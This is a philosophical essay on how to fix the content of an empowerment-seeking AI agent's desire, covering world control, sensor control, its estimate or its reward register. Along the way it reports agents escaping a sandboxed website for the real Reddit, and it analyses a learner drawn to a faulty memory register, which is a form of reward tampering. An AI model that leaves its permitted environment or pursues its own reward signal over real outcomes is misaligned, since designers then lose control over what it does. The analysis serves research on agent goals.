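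A theory of desire also has to allow for an agent that mistakenly takes its desire to be satisfied. This mistake is impossible if the desire is for "control or an error that looks like it", because the error would satisfy the desire too. A theory on which a desire is for whatever makes it go away has a similar problem. As Wittgenstein objected to Russell, it implies that if a punch in the stomach takes away someone's appetite for an apple, the punch is what they wanted.

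### The argument

The argument that nothing settles what the agent wants has three premises and a conclusion.

1. If the agent's desire has a particular content, some fact about its selection history, its internal workings or its dispositions gives it that content.
2. In the situations that those facts concern, the four candidates occurred together.
3. No fact of these kinds favours one candidate over the others.
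4. So none of the four candidates is the content of the agent's desire.

The conclusion follows from the first and third premises. The second premise only partly supports the third, because the heart's pumping and thumping also occur together, and selection still favoured only the pumping.

One might reply that the agent wants all four things at once. Artiga considers a similar reply about a dragonfly whose neurons fire when a mosquito flies past. If the neurons represented everything that helped dragonflies survive, they would represent a black, small, nutritious, unpoisoned, fitness-enhancing mosquito, a conclusion that neither biologists nor anyone else would accept. Some philosophers instead accept that some contents are indeterminate and deny that this is much of a problem.

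To defeat premise 1, one could find another source of content. The agent's designers are an obvious one. Fodor imagines a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots, but she selects them for their price, because that is what she has in mind. Natural selection has nothing in mind, which is why Fodor thinks that it can't settle what the frog's state is about. Programmers do have purposes, so the example agent seems closer to the zinnias than to the frog. But the grandmother's purpose doesn't make her zinnias want to be sold. Similarly, a programmer who wants the agent to control the world has not thereby made the agent want it. (If a designer's purposes count as part of the agent's selection history, they threaten premise 3 instead.)

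Martínez argues that content also depends partly on which properties occur together in real kinds. Peaches are a real kind because their colour, shape and food value have common causes. This helps with Democritus, but it's less clear that everything an agent can influence forms a kind.

Premise 2 fails if the candidates differed in a relevant situation, and which situations are relevant depends on the theory. For selection-history theories, they are the situations in which the agent or its parts were trained or chosen. A learner's estimator starts out untrained, so its early estimates probably differed from the agent's real control. But finding such cases wouldn't be enough to settle what the agent wants. The peaches and the orange round things also differed in one case out of ten, and the informative fact was which of them did Democritus good. For dispositional theories, the relevant situations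 include merely possible ones, such as the four rooms. If premise 2 covers those, it is false. Defenders of the argument would then have to rely on premise 3 and claim that the agent's choices in the four rooms can be interpreted in more than one way.

Premise 3 is the easiest to challenge, because a single difference between the candidates could refute it. The philosopher Karen Neander proposes one such difference for perception: a visual system responds to light as a means of responding to dogs, but not the reverse. Ruth Millikan, also a philosopher, looks at what the mechanism that *uses* a state needs to do its job. A dragonfly's motor system needs a mosquito to be there, whatever pattern of light is on the retina. Artiga agrees that this solves the horizontal problem but thinks it leaves the vertical one unsolved, since the mosquito's size and its food value both helped the motor system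 succeed.

It is hard to say what the equivalent of the mosquito would be for the example agent. A dragonfly that catches only patterns of light starves, but a learning rule works the same way whether or not the high number it receives comes from a faulty register. Premise 3 would also be false if different theories supported different candidates, for instance if selection history supported the register value and internal role supported sensor control. Someone would then still have to show which theory was right before we knew what the agent wants.

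### When the evidence runs out

Two people visit the same café every afternoon, one for the coffee and the other for the warmth. Each wants something definite, but a stranger who sees them only through the window lacks the evidence to tell which is which. If their wants were *indeterminate*, there would be no fact for the stranger to discover, even with complete knowledge of both people.

Research on reward functions shows how little behaviour alone can reveal. A reward function assigns a number to each state of an environment, and an optimal agent acts to collect as much reward as it can over time. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell asked which reward functions would make an agent's observed behaviour optimal, if its environment is known. Let the matrix P give the probabilities of moving between states when the agent does what it usually does, and let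 Pₐ give them when it takes some other action a. Let R list the rewards, and let γ, a number below 1, be the discount on later rewards. The behaviour is optimal if and only if, for every alternative action,

$$(P - P_a)(I - \gamma P)^{-1}R \ge 0$$

The term (I − γP)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it acts as usual. The inequality therefore means that the agent would never do better by taking the other action once and then returning to its usual behavior. Many reward functions meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because no action is then better than any other. If an agent walks straight from the mouth of the corridor to the open floor and stays there, its reward could be one point for each turn on the open floor, an amount equal to its empowerment, or zero everywhere.

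Ng and Russell assumed that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), dropped that assumption and treated behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a decision procedure. The same behaviour could then come from an agent that seeks empowerment and chooses well, one that hates empowerment and always chooses the worst option by its own standards, or one that has no preferences and follows a fixed rule. They showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some of these strange combinations are almost as simple as the simplest one that fits the behaviour.

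Similarly, the planner's choice of the room that its model gets wrong does not show what it wants, because different combinations of wants and mistakes could explain the same choice.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which differences between reward functions can't be detected from various kinds of data, such as optimal behaviour or comparisons between possible courses of events. Some of these differences don't matter. Doubling every reward leaves the same actions best in any environment, and it would be odd to say that the agent now wants something else. Other differences stay hidden in one environment but lead to different choices when the environment works differently, as the four candidates do once the agent leaves the ordinary workshop.

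These results concern what an observer can infer from a particular kind of data. They do not prove that a desire's content is indeterminate, because other facts may determine it. Suppose one program computes its empowerment before every move, and another reads its moves from a long table that happens to match. The two behave identically, so no one could tell them apart by watching, but anyone who opened the files would see the difference. An argument from these theorems to indeterminacy needs the further premise that only behaviour can give a desire its content.

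A strictly behavioural version of the dispositional theory does add this. Appealing to what the agent *would* do in other situations doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies even when the observer knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. Someone who holds this version has to either assume something more, for instance that agents are mostly rational, or accept that there is no fact about whether the agent seeks empowerment or hates it and chooses badly.

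## How far estimates depart from control in agents that have been built

According to premise 2, world control, sensor control, the estimate and the register value occurred together in the situations that matter. They do on the grid with the corridor, because the planner has an exact model and can list every cell within reach. Few working agents can do that. Most learners rely on a trained neural network, and the size and direction of its errors depend on how it makes its estimates.

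### Guessing the action from the outcome

The estimator that Mohamed and Rezende built, which infers the agent's actions from their outcome, relies on the fact that mutual information is symmetrical: an action reveals as much about the outcome as the outcome reveals about the action. For a starting state s, a sequence of actions A and the state S′ that follows it,

$$I(A;S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s)$$

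The agent draws its own actions, so it can calculate the first term. The second term is the uncertainty about the actions that remains once the outcome is known. Calculating it requires p(a | s′, s), the true probability of each action sequence given where the agent started and ended up. The agent doesn't know this probability, so Mohamed and Rezende replace it with q(a | s′, s), an estimate from a neural network called the *decoder*.

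This replacement can lower the result but cannot raise it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, is never negative:

$$\sum_a p(a \mid s', s)\log_2 \frac{p(a \mid s', s)}{q(a \mid s', s)} \ge 0$$

Averaging this over outcomes and rearranging gives H(A | S′, s) ≤ −E[log₂ q(A | S′, s)], and so

$$I(A;S' \mid s) \ge H(A \mid s) + E[\log_2 q(A \mid S', s)]$$

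The right-hand side is the *variational lower bound*. It falls short of the true value by the average divergence between p and q, so it is exact only when the decoder's probabilities are the true ones.

Suppose an agent has eight actions and tries each equally often, so H(A) is 3 bits. Each action leads to a different outcome, so the agent's true empowerment is also 3 bits. If a half-trained decoder always gives the right action a probability of one half, the second term is log₂ ½, or −1, and the estimate is 2 bits. Now suppose that in another state the same eight actions lead to only four outcomes, two actions to each. Even a perfect decoder can only give each of the two possible actions a probability of one half, so the estimate is again 2 bits, but here it equals the true empowerment.

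| Decoder | Distinct outcomes | Probability it gives the right action | Estimate (bits) | True value (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, guesses evenly | 8 | 1/8 | 0 | 3 |
| Half-trained | 8 | 1/2 | 2 | 3 |
| Perfect | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Perfect | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Confident and wrong | 8 | 1/16 | −1 | 3 |

The half-trained decoder's estimate for eight outcomes equals the perfect decoder's estimate for four, so an agent comparing the two estimates would not prefer the place with more outcomes. If the half-trained decoder were slightly worse and gave the right action a probability of 0.45, its estimate would be 1.85 bits and the agent would go to the place with less control. The −1 in the last row doesn't correspond to any amount of control, because mutual information is never negative.

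The learner ultimately receives only an approximation of the bound. Mohamed and Rezende alternate between improving the decoder and shifting the actions towards those it can identify, then fit another network that directly outputs an estimate for any state. They fit this network by minimizing squared error, so its output can be above or below the bound. Ji and colleagues' system for Crafter also uses a decoder, a classifier that identifies a skill from its outcome. A state from which the agent could do a great deal will score poorly until the classifier has learned to tell the skills apart.

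### Noise that looks like control

Estimates can also be too high. Suppose the agent with eight actions faces a screen of random static that shows one of a thousand equally likely patterns, whatever the agent does. Its true empowerment is 0. If the agent tries each action once, it will see eight different patterns about 97 percent of the time. Mutual information calculated directly from such a record is 3 bits, the highest value that eight actions allow, because each action led to exactly one pattern, which makes H(S | A) 0, and the eight patterns occurred equally often, which makes H(S) 3 bits.

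A decoder can make the same mistake by memorizing the eight pairs. It will give every recorded action a probability of 1, which makes the estimate 3 bits. The proof that the bound can't exceed the true value applies to the average over everything that could happen, but this estimate averages over only eight trials, all of which the decoder had already seen. On new static, its guesses will be no better than chance, and the estimate will fall to 0 or below.

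An agent that seeks high estimates should correct overestimates of its control more readily than underestimates. If it overestimates its control over the static, it will go to the screen and collect trials that show the estimate is wrong. It will tend to stay away from places where it underestimates its control, so it may never discover the error. Mohamed and Rezende train their decoder on the agent's recent experience, so the errors left after training in a learner like theirs should mostly be underestimates, in places the agent rarely visits.

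More data reduces these errors, but there is a limit to what data alone can guarantee. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that takes N samples and returns a number which, whatever the world is like, has at least a 99 percent chance of not exceeding the true mutual information. They proved that if N is at least 50, such a method will, with a probability of at least 96 percent, return no more than

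$$2\ln N + 5$$

in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. With a million samples, the ceiling is about 47 bits. Raising it to 100 bits would take more than 90 trillion samples.

The proof compares a variable that has an enormous number of rare values with a second variable that has far fewer, but still so many that N samples will almost never include the same rare value twice. Samples from the two variables look alike, but the second has much less entropy, which limits how much information it can share. Since the method must not overestimate the information shared by the second variable, it has to return a low estimate for both.

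This limit doesn't affect the agent with eight actions, because even 50 samples allow a guarantee of up to 18 bits. It could matter for a robot with a camera and a long planning horizon. But the theorem covers only methods that use nothing except the samples. An agent that draws its own actions already knows H(A) and can test a finished decoder on fresh trials, so the lookalike argument doesn't apply to it. The limit applies fully to an observer estimating someone else's control from recordings. For large values, McAllester and Stratos propose subtracting one estimated entropy from another. This works well in their experiments but gives up the guarantee, so the result can be too high or too low.

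### Pendulums and mazes

In a few small worlds, engineers can calculate empowerment independently and check an estimator against it. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, did this for a ball in a box and for a pendulum that a motor can push. The ball has the most empowerment in the middle of the box, away from the walls. The pendulum has the most when it is balanced upright, since gravity will then help to carry it wherever the motor tips it. (Their calculation for the pendulum approximates its motion over three short time steps, so it isn't quite exact either.)

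Zhao and colleagues compared five estimators of empowerment, including their own, which treats the path from actions to readings as a linear channel with Gaussian noise and learns the channel's strength from samples. All five correctly mapped empowerment across the box, but Mohamed and Rezende's estimator did not do so for the pendulum. A controller trained with that estimator as its reward failed to keep the pendulum upright reliably, while one trained with Zhao and colleagues' estimator succeeded. When the input was camera images, Mohamed and Rezende's estimator again failed to give the upright position a high value.

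In this case, the learner's estimate diverged from its actual empowerment during training, by enough to change which position scored best. The evidence comes from a paper proposing a competing method. Mohamed and Rezende report that behaviour based on their estimate matches behaviour based on exact calculation where they could do both. The two findings are compatible, since an estimator can be reliable in simple worlds and fail in harder ones. Zhao and colleagues also had to rescale the maps before comparing them, because the estimators' outputs were on different scales. The same estimate in two agents could therefore represent quite different amounts of control, even if both agents ranked every state correctly.

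The better estimator was also wrong at first. In Zhao and colleagues' pendulum agent, the map of empowerment took about 200,000 steps to settle, and the controller kept changing until about a million. So for the first fifth of training, the agent's reward came from a map that had not yet settled.

Some learners also receive reward for something besides empowerment. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* describes an agent with two networks that predict its next sensor reading, one from the current reading alone and the other from the current reading and the action. The agent's internal reward is the amount by which knowing the action improves the prediction. Maximizing this reward also maximizes a lower bound on empowerment under three assumptions, including that the two networks' internal codes are interchangeable. The agent solved a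 three-room maze after an average of 670,000 frames, compared with 6.7 million for an agent without the internal reward, but it had no reliable advantage in a task with a key and a locked door. These results show that the internal reward can be useful, but they do not show that it follows the agent's empowerment.

The program adds this internal reward to the game's reward, and the agent learns from the sum. When the agent reaches the goal, the value in its register jumps, although the agent has gained no control. Zhao and colleagues similarly rewarded an agent for reaching a goal and added its estimated empowerment, multiplied by a weight. The agent could reach the goal through a narrow tunnel or a wider one that took longer. As they increased the weight, it came to prefer the wider tunnel. In both experiments, the estimate and the register value differed by design whenever the agent succeeded.

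### Language models in shops and on websites

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) uses empowerment to measure how capable language models are when they act by writing commands. The paper estimates "effective empowerment", a form of on-policy empowerment defined as the average information that the agent's action carries about the state of the world a random number of steps later. This definition refers to the underlying state, but the estimator uses only the text that the agent reads.

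An agent's on-policy empowerment can change a lot while its maximum empowerment stays the same. When Song and colleagues stopped asking an agent on a small grid to reason before it moved, its effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01. The grid and the available moves did not change, so the agent could still have had as much control from any given position.

Song and colleagues' estimator, EELMA, trains a network to pick the true later observation out of a batch drawn mostly from other runs. The network does this once with the current observation alone and once with the action as well, and the estimate is how much the action raises the true observation's score. They acknowledge that this equals effective empowerment only if two leftover terms cancel, which nothing guarantees. Each of the two training scores is a lower bound on an amount of information, but their difference is neither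 a lower nor an upper bound.

They checked EELMA on text versions of two puzzles, a five-by-five grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks between rods. On the grid, EELMA's average estimate was 0.149 bits, against 0.134 from a direct count of what followed each action. On the Tower of Hanoi, it was 0.223 bits against 0.295. The rank correlation across individual states was 0.80 to 0.94, so EELMA mostly put states in the same order as the direct count, even where the amounts differed. The direct count is itself a naive estimate from 800 recorded runs, and chance may have raised it somewhat, as in the example of the static.

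Song and colleagues then had a language model reword every observation. On the grid, the direct count fell from 0.134 bits to 0.011, probably because almost every description of a starting position now occurred only once, with a single action, leaving no other action to compare. EELMA still worked well on the grid, where its average was 0.155 bits. For the Tower of Hanoi, the paper's figures conflict. One table gives a typical error of only 0.127 bits for the reworded text, but an appendix gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits when the true average is 0.295. If both figures cover the same states, the typical error can't be that small when the average is 0.27 bits too low.

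τ-bench is a set of simulated customer-service jobs in which an agent looks up and changes records by calling software tools. Song and colleagues used it to test three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. On airline jobs, the larger models had higher estimated empowerment and did better. On retail jobs, where every model failed at least 93 percent of the time, the smaller models had higher estimated empowerment. They made up invalid tool calls, and the system replied with different error messages depending on the call, so EELMA gave them a high score.

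These agents were in a situation much like the booth with the screen. Their calls could bring about many different readings but changed nothing in the shop's orders or accounts. If world control means control over those records, the agents had sensor control without world control, though no one had set out to separate the two. The estimate was right about the messages, which did depend on the calls.

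On WebArena, a benchmark built from copies of real websites, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model left the copy of Reddit in 43 of 106 runs, usually for the real Reddit. Leaving raised the model's estimated empowerment, though the model did badly at the tasks. Song and colleagues describe the control it gained as genuine but irrelevant to the task. Whether the estimate overstated the agent's world control depends on whether pages outside the benchmark count as part of the world.

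In another test, an agent had to find a username and password before it could use a shop's administration pages. The average estimate was 0.268 bits for entering valid details and −0.094 bits for entering invalid ones. Valid details should score higher, because logging in lets the agent do much more. But the negative figure, like the one for the confident but wrong decoder, is an error in the estimator, not a small amount of control.

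Song and colleagues also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to estimate empowerment from a written definition and some statistics about each state. They report that it overestimated by a factor of 10 to 25. But they told it to answer on a scale from 0 to 10, while the correct answers were fractions of a bit, so the difference in units may explain much of the discrepancy.

None of the agents in these tests received EELMA's output as a reward, so the tests did not shape the agents' behavior. The tests do show how an estimate can differ from actual control, and how control of text can differ from control of records.

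### An assistant trained on predictable text

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, did use an idea derived from empowerment in training, but the empowerment belonged to someone else. They wanted a programming assistant that would write the routine parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. A programmer's next piece of text can't tell anyone more about the future of the program than there was uncertainty about that text to begin with:

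$$I(\text{next text};\text{future} \mid \text{text so far}) \le H(\text{next text} \mid \text{text so far})$$

They estimate the right-hand side from a single example, as the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to what the programmer actually wrote next. If the text was predictable, the estimate is low, and writing it would have given the programmer little influence. For each training example, they therefore keep the longest continuation whose estimated probability stays above a threshold and train the assistant to produce it. In their simulated tests, the threshold was about 80 percent.

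They compute the predictability of text as a stand-in for the programmer's empowerment. The inequality supports this in only one direction, because predictable text can't carry much influence, but unpredictable text may not carry much either. For example, whether a programmer will begin a comment with "add the totals" or "sum the values" is hard to guess, but the choice doesn't affect what the program does. An assistant that stopped there would have left the programmer a decision that didn't matter. The estimate also depends on how well the language model predicts this particular programmer. In the training data, the "programmer" was a language model, Gemma 3, which had attempted 4,138 competition problems.

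The assistant did well on the measures Ellis and colleagues chose. It raised the success rate of a simulated programmer by an average of 192 percent over a conventionally fine-tuned assistant. In a study with 18 people, 78 percent said they would enjoy using it more than an untrained assistant limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions and 6.2 percent of the other assistant's, and they deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it. It also made fewer and shorter suggestions, which may account for some of the preference. None of these figures measures how much the programmers' choices influenced their programs, so Ellis and colleagues didn't test whether predictability and empowerment ever differed.

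This assistant also has no reward register holding an estimate of empowerment. Ellis and colleagues calculated the probabilities once, before training, to decide where to cut each example. The finished assistant only continues text. Although its training aimed at empowerment, it is neither a planner nor a learner in the sense the argument requires.

### How much of premise 2 survives

Premise 2 is true of the planner on the grid, which has an exact model and a sensor that shows everything the planner can affect. If the premise means that the four candidates never separated during training, it is false of most learners. An untrained decoder gives an estimate near 0 even where the agent has 3 bits of control, and every learner that relies on a decoder starts with an untrained one. The pendulum shows that the separation can also last and can affect which state the agent prefers.

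The evidence better supports a weaker version of the premise, that the estimate ranks states in roughly the same order as their true empowerment. That order mostly determines how a learner behaves, and a good estimator gets much of it right by the end of training, at least in small worlds where someone has checked. In larger worlds nobody can calculate the true value, so we can only assume that the rankings agree. A decoder's errors also probably vary in size between states, because it gets more training on some than on others, so they may not cancel out when the agent compares two states.

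The other pairs of candidates differ less often. The estimate and the register value are identical in an agent that has no other source of reward and whose memory works properly. They differ in the experiments that add a reward from a game, but only because the designers chose to make them differ. World control and sensor control are the same in the fully visible grids and pendulums on which engineers have trained most of these agents, provided that the visible state counts as the world. The retail agents are the best example of a difference between these two kinds of control, and their training did not depend on the estimate.

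For agents that learn, the evidence against premise 2 is strong for the pair of sensor control and the estimate, but weak for the pair of world control and sensor control. Whether a separation between two of these early in training can help determine what an agent wants depends on which of the two caused the agent to learn as it did. That is a question for theories that derive content from selection.

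## What teleosemantic theories say

According to teleosemantic theories, the content of a mental state depends on a function, and most defenders of these theories think a thing's function depends on its history. On the *etiological* account, a thing's function is what it or earlier things of its kind did that explains why it exists now. Earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping, so a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, even though it is failing to perform it. Similarly, a desire can be for something it never brings about.

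The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that X has the function Z if X results in Z and X is there because it results in Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man gripping an electrified pole. His grip lets the current through, and the current stops him from letting go. The grip meets Wright's conditions, but letting the current through isn't its function. Later versions therefore require a process of selection. *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of David Papineau's 1993 book *Philosophical Naturalism*, counts learning as one such process. A pigeon that has learned to press a bar presses it in order to get food, because pressing has brought it food before.

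### Designers and training

The planner on the grid has never learned anything. Its programmers gave it an exact model and chose to have it compute empowerment rather than another quantity, such as novelty. That choice is the only selection in its history. Designers value empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, so they may have chosen the formula because it leads to preparedness as well as because it measures control.

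It is doubtful that a designer's choice can give an agent content of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory meant to explain where content comes from in the first place would be circular if its functions depended on anyone's intentions. On a strict view, the planner's aims derive entirely from its designers, as a printed sentence's meaning derives from the people who use the language.

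Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, also would not attribute aims to such a planner. He argues that agents need a history of learning, so a system that only plans with a model its programmers supplied is not an agent. A planner that had learned its own model would have a better claim to being one. Butlin's example is R-Max, which learns where each action leads and how much reward each state brings, then chooses by looking several steps ahead. The greedy planner might still fall short, because it compares only neighbouring cells and never gives up empowerment now to get more later. But designers' choices do seem to give functions to corkscrews and thermostats, so we can also ask what the planner would want if those choices counted.

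The learner also has a history of training. According to Butlin, natural selection and learning from feedback have the same structure. In both, something with changeable features receives inputs from an environment and produces outputs, and feedback determines which features persist. These features are the traits of a population in natural selection and the connection strengths in a neural network. A feature's function is to have whatever effect caused it to persist. In the learner, connection strengths persist if they lead to high values in the reward register.

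Butlin adds that every real learning method comes from natural selection or design, and so has a function of its own. The learner therefore has two histories. Its designers built it to seek control, and its training shaped what it does.

### What the users of a state need

Ruth Millikan treats every representation as a message from a producer, which makes it, to a consumer, which uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. To find out what the slap means, Millikan looks at the occasions when diving helped beavers survive and asks what had to be true for it to help. There had to be danger nearby, so the slap means danger. It would still mean danger if most slaps were false alarms, provided that responding to the real alarms helped beavers survive enough.

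In the planner, the model and the calculation produce a number for each neighbouring cell, and the consumer is the part of the program that compares the numbers and picks a move. If the designers' choice gives the consumer a job, it is to put the agent where it will be prepared for later needs. The consumer can do this as intended only if higher numbers go with more options that the agent really has. The numbers are therefore about the agent's options, not about themselves.

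On Millikan's approach, a desire guides its users towards a result, and its content is the result they have the function of bringing about. If that function includes preparedness, control over a machine that makes parts can contribute to it, but control over pictures on a screen can't. The theory therefore supports world control for the planner, and the variables that count are the ones the designers wanted the agent to be ready to affect. It also supports world control for the learner if the designers' aims count. If only training counts, the answer depends on what the learning rule requires.

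The philosopher Paul Pietroski objects to this verdict with a story, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about imaginary colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that occurs when they see red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. According to Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. But the kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would happily run towards a red flag planted among snorf.

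The planner would enter the booth just as readily. Millikan accepts her theory's result for the kimu. Someone who accepts the same result for the planner must say that the planner chooses the booth by mistake, even though it correctly predicts every reading there.

### Where a desire's job ends

Papineau begins with desires and explains beliefs in terms of them. *The Teleological Theory of Representation* identifies a desire's satisfaction condition with "that effect which it is the desire's biological purpose to produce". A belief is then true if the actions it leads to would satisfy the desires behind them. Since a desire for food has a long series of useful effects, ending in descendants, the theory needs a rule for which of them is the satisfaction condition.

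In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) holds that a desire's content depends on its *specific function*. A part's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce, at the level of analysis where it counts as a single part. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. Hearts also help to deliver oxygen, but if no oxygen arrives, the lungs may be at fault. Likewise, a desire for water has done its job once water is in the body, even if a bad stomach keeps the water from doing any good.

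Under this rule, the planner's aim stops short of preparedness. The planner, which picks the agent's moves, has done its job once many distinguishable sensor readings are within reach, because that is the quantity in the designers' formula. If the readings are only pictures on a screen, the agent still has what it wants, even though having it is useless there. Papineau's chapter makes a similar point about sex, which people desire even when it can't lead to children. His theory therefore favours sensor control as what the planner wants.

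But asking which part failed could also lead us to treat too early a step as the planner's aim. Suppose the camera breaks just after the agent reaches the workshop. The agent has lost its sensor control, but the planner didn't fail, so perhaps its job was only to reach the workshop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about whether specific functions fully determine what desires are for.

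It also raises the problem of new desires, such as a man's wish to bury his broken phone under a magnolia. Nothing can have selected that desire for its effects, because nobody had it before. Papineau can reply that people build new desires out of concepts that already have content. The example agent doesn't have this problem, because it has at most one desire, which comes with its design.

### What the estimate responds to

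Karen Neander's theory is about perception, so it applies most directly to the agent's estimate. In her theory, a perceptual state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to by producing that state. A system can't have the function of responding to something it was never sensitive to. The frog's eye was never sensitive to food value, so its state represents small, dark, moving things, including pellets. If a system responds to light as a means of responding to dogs, its state represents the dogs rather than the light.

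The planner's calculation responds to differences in readings. It has never responded to preparedness, or to differences between parts that the camera can't distinguish, so the estimate isn't about either. If the designers chose the calculation as a means of responding to differences in what the camera sees, the estimate is about how many visible differences the agent can make. Differences between pictures on a screen are visible, so the estimate is correct in the booth, just as the frog is correct about the pellet. This counts as world control over whatever the camera can see, including screens. It ranks the four rooms in the same order as sensor control does, but the two would differ if, for example, someone fed false signals into the camera's cable.

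It is harder to argue that the learner's estimate is about anything beyond its sensor readings. Training kept the changes that made the decoder better at inferring actions from those readings, whatever had caused them, so the estimate is more plausibly about control of the sensors.

This doesn't prove that the agent wants control, because an agent could estimate its control correctly and want only a high estimate. But if the estimate is about control, the agent can choose by it without wanting a high estimate for its own sake, just as a traveller can choose hotels by their star ratings without caring about stars.

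### The case for the register

Fred Dretske thought that learning gives a state its function. Suppose a bird pecks at various things, finds that red pellets taste good, and learns to seek them out. Before the bird learned this, some state of its visual system already occurred whenever red pellets were in view. Learning connected the state to pecking because of that correlation, which gave the state the function of indicating red pellets. In Dretske's terms, which Buckner uses in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, the state is the "triggering cause" of each peck. The earlier correlation between the state and red pellets is the "structuring cause", which explains why the state leads to pecking at all.

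Dretske's account of desire starts from what makes such learning possible. Thirst makes water rewarding, so a thirsty rat repeats whatever got it water. Dretske therefore counts thirst as a desire for water. In general, a basic desire is for the kind of outcome that strengthens behaviour while the animal has the desire. J. T. Whyte's theory also appeals to reinforcement, but in a dispositional form. On Dretske's account, the planner has no basic desires because it doesn't learn, and the learner's basic desires depend on which outcome strengthens its behaviour.

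Q-learning, a common learning rule that Butlin describes, shows why the answer might be a high register value. The program stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After each action, it adjusts this value in proportion to

$$R + \gamma Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where R is the reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new state. Suppose the stored value is 1 and the episode then ends, so there is no later value to add. If the agent has gained 3 bits of control and the register correctly holds 3, the expression equals 2, and the program raises the value. If the agent has gained no control but a memory fault has written 3, the expression also equals 2. If it has gained 3 bits but an untrained decoder gives an estimate of 0, the expression equals −1, and the program *lowers* the value of an action that gave it control.

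The learning rule responds only to the number in the register, so the agent's control can explain a policy's survival only by affecting that number. Changing the number changes which policies survive, even if the agent's control stays the same. A function is an effect that explains why something persisted, so the policy's function seems to be to produce high register values. Producing high estimates is a less plausible function, because in agents that also receive reward from a game, the learning rule responds to the sum of the estimate and that reward. On Dretske's theory, then, the learner seems to want a high register value.

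Butlin offers some support for this conclusion. He distinguishes the functions of a system's parts from the goals of the whole system. A heart has a function but no goals. A reinforcement learner has a goal because it uses information about the results of its outputs to change itself in ways that make greater reward more likely. Much of its behaviour can then be explained by how that behaviour contributes to reward over a whole episode, and Butlin thinks this is what it means to have a goal. The learner's goal would therefore be greater reward.

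However, Butlin doesn't need to say whether "reward" means the number in memory or whatever that number measures. His main example, a program that plays Atari games, gets its reward from the game's score, and he doesn't consider cases where the score and the program's record of it differ. He also says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. His account supports the register as what the agent wants only if the goal is the number itself and a goal in his sense determines what a desire is about.

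### Descendants, food and numbers

Biologists say that the heart's function is to pump, because pumping is its particular contribution to survival and reproduction. Pumping explains why hearts persist only because it affects how many descendants animals leave. A similar argument would conclude from this that the heart's function is to produce descendants and not to pump, but then lungs and kidneys would have the same function too. People treat learning in a similar way. The pigeon presses the bar for food, even though some signal in its brain strengthens the habit.

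The learner's policy might therefore be for control, even though training kept it only because of the number. This reply works for a learner whose register value rose only when it gained control. Gaining control was how its policy produced high numbers, just as pumping was how hearts helped to produce descendants. Control and a high number are both effects of the policy that explain why it persisted. Papineau's rule would favour control, because control comes earlier in the sequence.

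The comparison with the pigeon is weaker, because there is a second reason to say that the pigeon wants food. Natural selection shaped its brain so that food would produce the signal, and a pigeon that got the signal from an electrode instead would starve. A learner that gets 99 from a memory fault comes to no harm, and its training does nothing to restore the link between the number and control. Only its designers would have reason to restore it. But Butlin argues that learning methods have functions of their own. If those include functions that come from design, the memory fault is a malfunction, and the 99 is no more evidence of what the agent wants than the electrode's signal is of what pigeons want.

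If the designers' aims don't count, the case for control depends on what happened in training. If the learner never received a high number without having control, control is at least as good a candidate for what the learner wants as the register is. Otherwise, the register is the better candidate.

### Training in the four rooms

The four rooms show how training history could change the verdict. Suppose a learner spends long enough in all of them to discover how much reward each gives. Its designers could leave all the faults in place during training or remove some beforehand.

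| Conditions during training | Register value in the workshop | In the booth | In the room the model gets wrong | In the room with the memory fault | Room the learner comes to favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All faults in place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 99 | The room with the memory fault |
| Memory repaired | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | The room the model gets wrong |
| Memory repaired and model corrected | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | The booth |
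| Both repaired and the screen removed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The workshop |

With all the faults in place, the learner favours a room where it has no control and its estimate is 0, so only the register value can explain its preference. Once the memory works, a high estimate could also explain it. Once the model is corrected, sensor control could too, but world control still couldn't, because the learner now prefers a room where it has no world control. When the screen is also removed, the learner favours the workshop, and all four candidates could explain why. World control is then part of how the policy produced its reward, and the reply about hearts applies.

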